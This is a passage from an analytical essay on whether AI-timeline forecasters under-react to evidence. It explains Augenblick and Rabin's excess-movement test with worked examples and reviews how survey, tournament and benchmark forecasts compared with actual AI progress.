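Both forecasters revise upwards every year. At the start, the first forecaster would have given three signs of fast progress in a row only a 6% chance, but the chance was 30% if progress really is fast. Her run of upward revisions is little help in predicting the next one. She now puts the probability of fast progress at 47%, and she gives the next sign a 49% chance of pointing to fast progress.

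To tell the two forecasters apart, we would need to know how much each piece of evidence should have counted, and people disagree about that for AI. For example, they disagree about whether a model that writes good essays is strong or weak evidence that human-level AI is near.

A single large upward revision is not very surprising either. Carlsmith notes that someone who gives an event a 1% chance should think she is less than 50% likely to ever reach 2%, and less than 10% likely to ever reach 10%. In general, the chance of ever reaching a higher probability is at most the current probability divided by the higher one. When Cotra gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2036, her chance of ever reaching her later figure of 35% could have been as high as 43%.

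### Augenblick and Rabin's test

Augenblick and Rabin's test checks whether someone updates coherently, even if we don't know what evidence she saw. It compares two quantities calculated from her successive probabilities for one event. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in her probability. Uncertainty at probability p is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero when she is sure either way. On average, a coherent forecaster's movement equals the fall in her uncertainty, so someone who keeps changing her mind should, on the whole, be becoming more certain.

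The proof takes one line of algebra. If she moves from p to q, then:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

Augenblick and Rabin call the left-hand side, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty, excess movement. The right-hand side averages zero because p is fixed before the news arrives and her possible values of q average to p.

Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2040, then 30%, then 20%:

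- Movement is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05.
- Uncertainty starts at 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and ends at 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the fall in uncertainty is −0.07.
- Excess movement is 0.05 − (−0.07) = 0.12.

Her forecasts moved around, and she ended up less certain than she began, so their excess movement was positive. On average, positive excess movement suggests over-reaction or forgetting earlier evidence, while under-reaction produces too little movement. Taken at face value, her forecasts are evidence against the claim that forecasters under-react.

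But one path proves nothing, because the equality holds only on average over all the paths she might have followed. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election if he avoids a gaffe every week until the vote. With three weeks left and an even chance of a gaffe each week, a coherent observer gives him a 12.5% chance of winning. If he makes no gaffes, her forecast rises to 25%, 50% and finally 100%. Her movement is 0.33, three times the fall in her uncertainty, and every revision is upwards, yet she has made no mistake. On the paths where he does make a gaffe, her movement is on average smaller than the fall in her uncertainty, which balances this path.

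Augenblick and Rabin calculate that when someone starts at 10% and eventually learns the answer, a single path is good evidence of incoherence only if its movement exceeds 1.64. The movement in our example is 0.05. Too little movement on a single path can never show incoherence, because a coherent person may approach the right answer in many tiny steps. Forecasts of AI by a fixed year could easily follow this pattern, falling slightly each year that AI does not arrive.

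The test is also poorly suited to steady drift in one direction. Any rise in probability that stays below 50% has positive excess movement, so even the under-reacting forecaster in the table above scores 0.10. Augenblick and Rabin say other tests are better at detecting drift. The simplest is to average the changes in probability over many questions and check whether the average differs from zero.

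For AI timelines, both tests should measure each change from the carried-forward probability rather than the previous probability, because the forecast event has not yet happened. Suppose the forecaster gave her three probabilities in 2020, 2025 and 2030, each time assuming a constant hazard rate.

| Step | Carried forward | New forecast | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
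| 2020 to 2025 | 7.6% | 30% | 0.050 | −0.140 | 0.190 |
| 2025 to 2030 | 21.2% | 20% | 0.000 | 0.007 | −0.007 |
| Total | | | 0.050 | −0.133 | 0.183 |

Elapsed time accounts for nearly all of her drop from 30% to 20%, although it looked like a change of mind. The excess movement rises from 0.12 to 0.18, and almost all of it comes from the first revision.

Nobody has enough data to run this test on AI timelines. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3, which would take about 60 independent paths like this one. Hundreds of people forecasting one event wouldn't provide independent paths, since they all respond to the same news. The forecasts would also have to be precise, because random error in the reported probabilities adds excess movement.

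The test has been practical in other fields. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. They found that the forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, which means that these forecasters, on average, revised too much.

Forecasters may update too much or too little depending on how strong the evidence is. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If AI forecasters are similar, they may overreact to each month's product launches and underreact to the occasional result that should substantially change their forecasts. The history of the "weakly general" question on Metaculus would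 fit this pattern. According to Asterisk, users cut about 20 years from the forecast date after the language model GPT-3 appeared, added 15 back for no clear reason, and then cut even more in 2022.

### Milestones with known outcomes

Forecasts of milestones that AI has since reached provide better evidence, because we can compare them with what happened instead of with later forecasts. However, they mostly test whether forecasters underestimated AI progress, which is different from under-reacting to new evidence. A forecaster who expects a milestone too late may have started with the wrong view. To show that she under-reacts, we need to see her revise her forecast and still expect the milestone too late.

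The researchers' forecasts for simple Python coding come close to showing that forecasters update too slowly. The median date for AI writing code for basic algorithms was 2026 in the 2016 survey and 2025 in the 2022 survey. Asterisk judges that AI could do this in 2021. With a constant hazard rate, six years of waiting would have moved the 2016 median to 2032. The 2022 respondents had therefore in effect moved the date seven years earlier, but were still four years late. However, only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also answered in 2016, and the questionnaire had no way to record a date in the past.

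The 2016 survey did well across all 32 tasks. Scott Alexander graded it for Asterisk in 2023 and found that six forecasts had been too early and six too late. Researchers had expected AI to beat the best human players at *StarCraft* and *Angry Birds* by 2020, and to fold laundry as well as the best humans by 2021 or 2022, but by Alexander's grading it had done none of these by 2023.

The 2022 survey looks far worse, with nine milestones reached earlier than expected and none later, partly because none could have been late by 2023. The earliest median date in the survey was 2024. A fairer check is to count the milestones AI reached before the date by which researchers gave them a 10% chance. Among the 29 tasks AI had not already achieved by the time of the survey, we would expect at most about three such cases, and there were at least five. That suggests researchers underestimated AI progress,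 though ChatGPT alone accounted for five of the nine early milestones. The grading is also rough, since Alexander's two tables differ on whether AI had achieved two of the tasks, transcribing accented speech and building a 3D model from a video.

Alexander also noticed that the median task's date had moved three years later between the two surveys. The date should move later as time passes if AI still can't do the task. A forecaster who spreads her probability evenly over the next 20 years has a median ten years away, and if six years pass without AI doing the task, her median should move exactly three years later. Alexander instead took the ideal to be a date that stays put unless new information arrives, so he saw the three-year shift as halfway between that ideal and a habit of always saying "ten years from now".

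Forecasts of benchmark scores, which measure AI on fixed sets of problems, have more often been too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, describes a contest that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021. Professional forecasters expected the best AI to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition maths problems, by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. AI did much better than they expected, and the forecasts in the contest for 2023 were also too low. Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 were good, however, with the MATH result at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the result on the MMLU exam questions at the 66th.

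The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports similar results for forecasts from 2022. AI experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the progress that AI later made on MATH, two other benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters gave it 9.7%. They gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. But the tournament's forecasters were not too cautious about technology in general. For example, the climate experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

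A more recent set of forecasts was closer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025.

| What they forecast for 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
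| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity problems | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters overestimated results on SWE-bench Verified and public concern, and greatly underestimated cybersecurity results and revenue. They were an unusual group, since half of them expected HLMI by 2030. People who already expect rapid progress may be less likely to underestimate it, but within this group, those who expected HLMI before 2030 did no better than the rest.

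The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel have been less accurate. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that at the end of 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. However, the set has only 15 problems, according to a comment under the post, so GPT-5.2 solved five, while the 2026 forecast implied about two.

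In April and May 2026, LEAP panelists forecast the length of software task that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR, the organisation that measures this, had already reported 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The median expert also gave an even chance of AI reaching eight hours by 2030. Under these two forecasts, the length would more than double in about eight months, then take three or four years to grow by the same factor again. Experts might have good reasons to expect such a slowdown, but the forecast resembles those that have turned out too low.

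These results are decent evidence that many forecasters have underestimated progress on benchmarks, and some evidence that they were slow to correct this. But they don't show how far to move a date for AGI. A forecaster might fully correct her benchmark forecasts and leave her AGI date alone because she thinks benchmarks are weak evidence about real work. Epoch AI cites this view of benchmarks as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who argues that it is decades away. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions was also unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk.

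### The forecast of AGI in October 2025

In a March 2023 comment on Chris_Leong's post, Gabe M extrapolated the trend in Metaculus forecasts for general AI, as the under-reaction argument implies forecasters should. He extended his two straight lines through the forecasts until the predicted arrival date was the same as the date of the forecast. The line through the whole history put AGI at 9 October 2025, and the steeper line, through forecasts from 2022 onwards, put it at 31 October 2023.

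Both days passed without Metaculus users concluding that general AI had arrived. At the end of October 2025, their median forecast was June 2033. Gabe M had said that his calculation assumed "similar updating in the future", but users did not keep updating that way. The method was already visibly fragile, because its two lines came from the same history but gave answers two years apart.

A straight line through forecast dates also requires larger and larger revisions. With a constant hazard rate, moving the median from 30 years away to 20 raises the chance of AGI within ten years from 21% to 29%. Moving it from 20 years away to 10 raises that chance to 50%, and moving it from 10 to almost zero raises it to nearly 100%. Each step shortens the median by about ten years, but the last changes the probability about six times as much as the first. News that justified the early steps would not be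 nearly strong enough to justify the last one.

Even if we knew that forecasters had under-reacted, we could not tell from the trend in their forecasts what those forecasts should be now. The under-reacting forecaster in the earlier example raised her probability of fast progress from 18% to 24% in her third year. If she kept adding six points a year, she would become certain of fast progress in about 13 years, whatever happened in the meantime. She should instead give her existing evidence its full weight, which would take her to 47% today. After that, the next sign could move her forecast in either direction.

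Extrapolation often works better for AI's measured performance than for people's opinions about it. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended current trends, partly because many of the quantities they were forecasting changed slowly. A benchmark score can keep rising because companies keep spending more on chips and research. But a coherent forecaster's dates will keep moving earlier at the same pace only if the news keeps exceeding her expectations, even after she has raised them.
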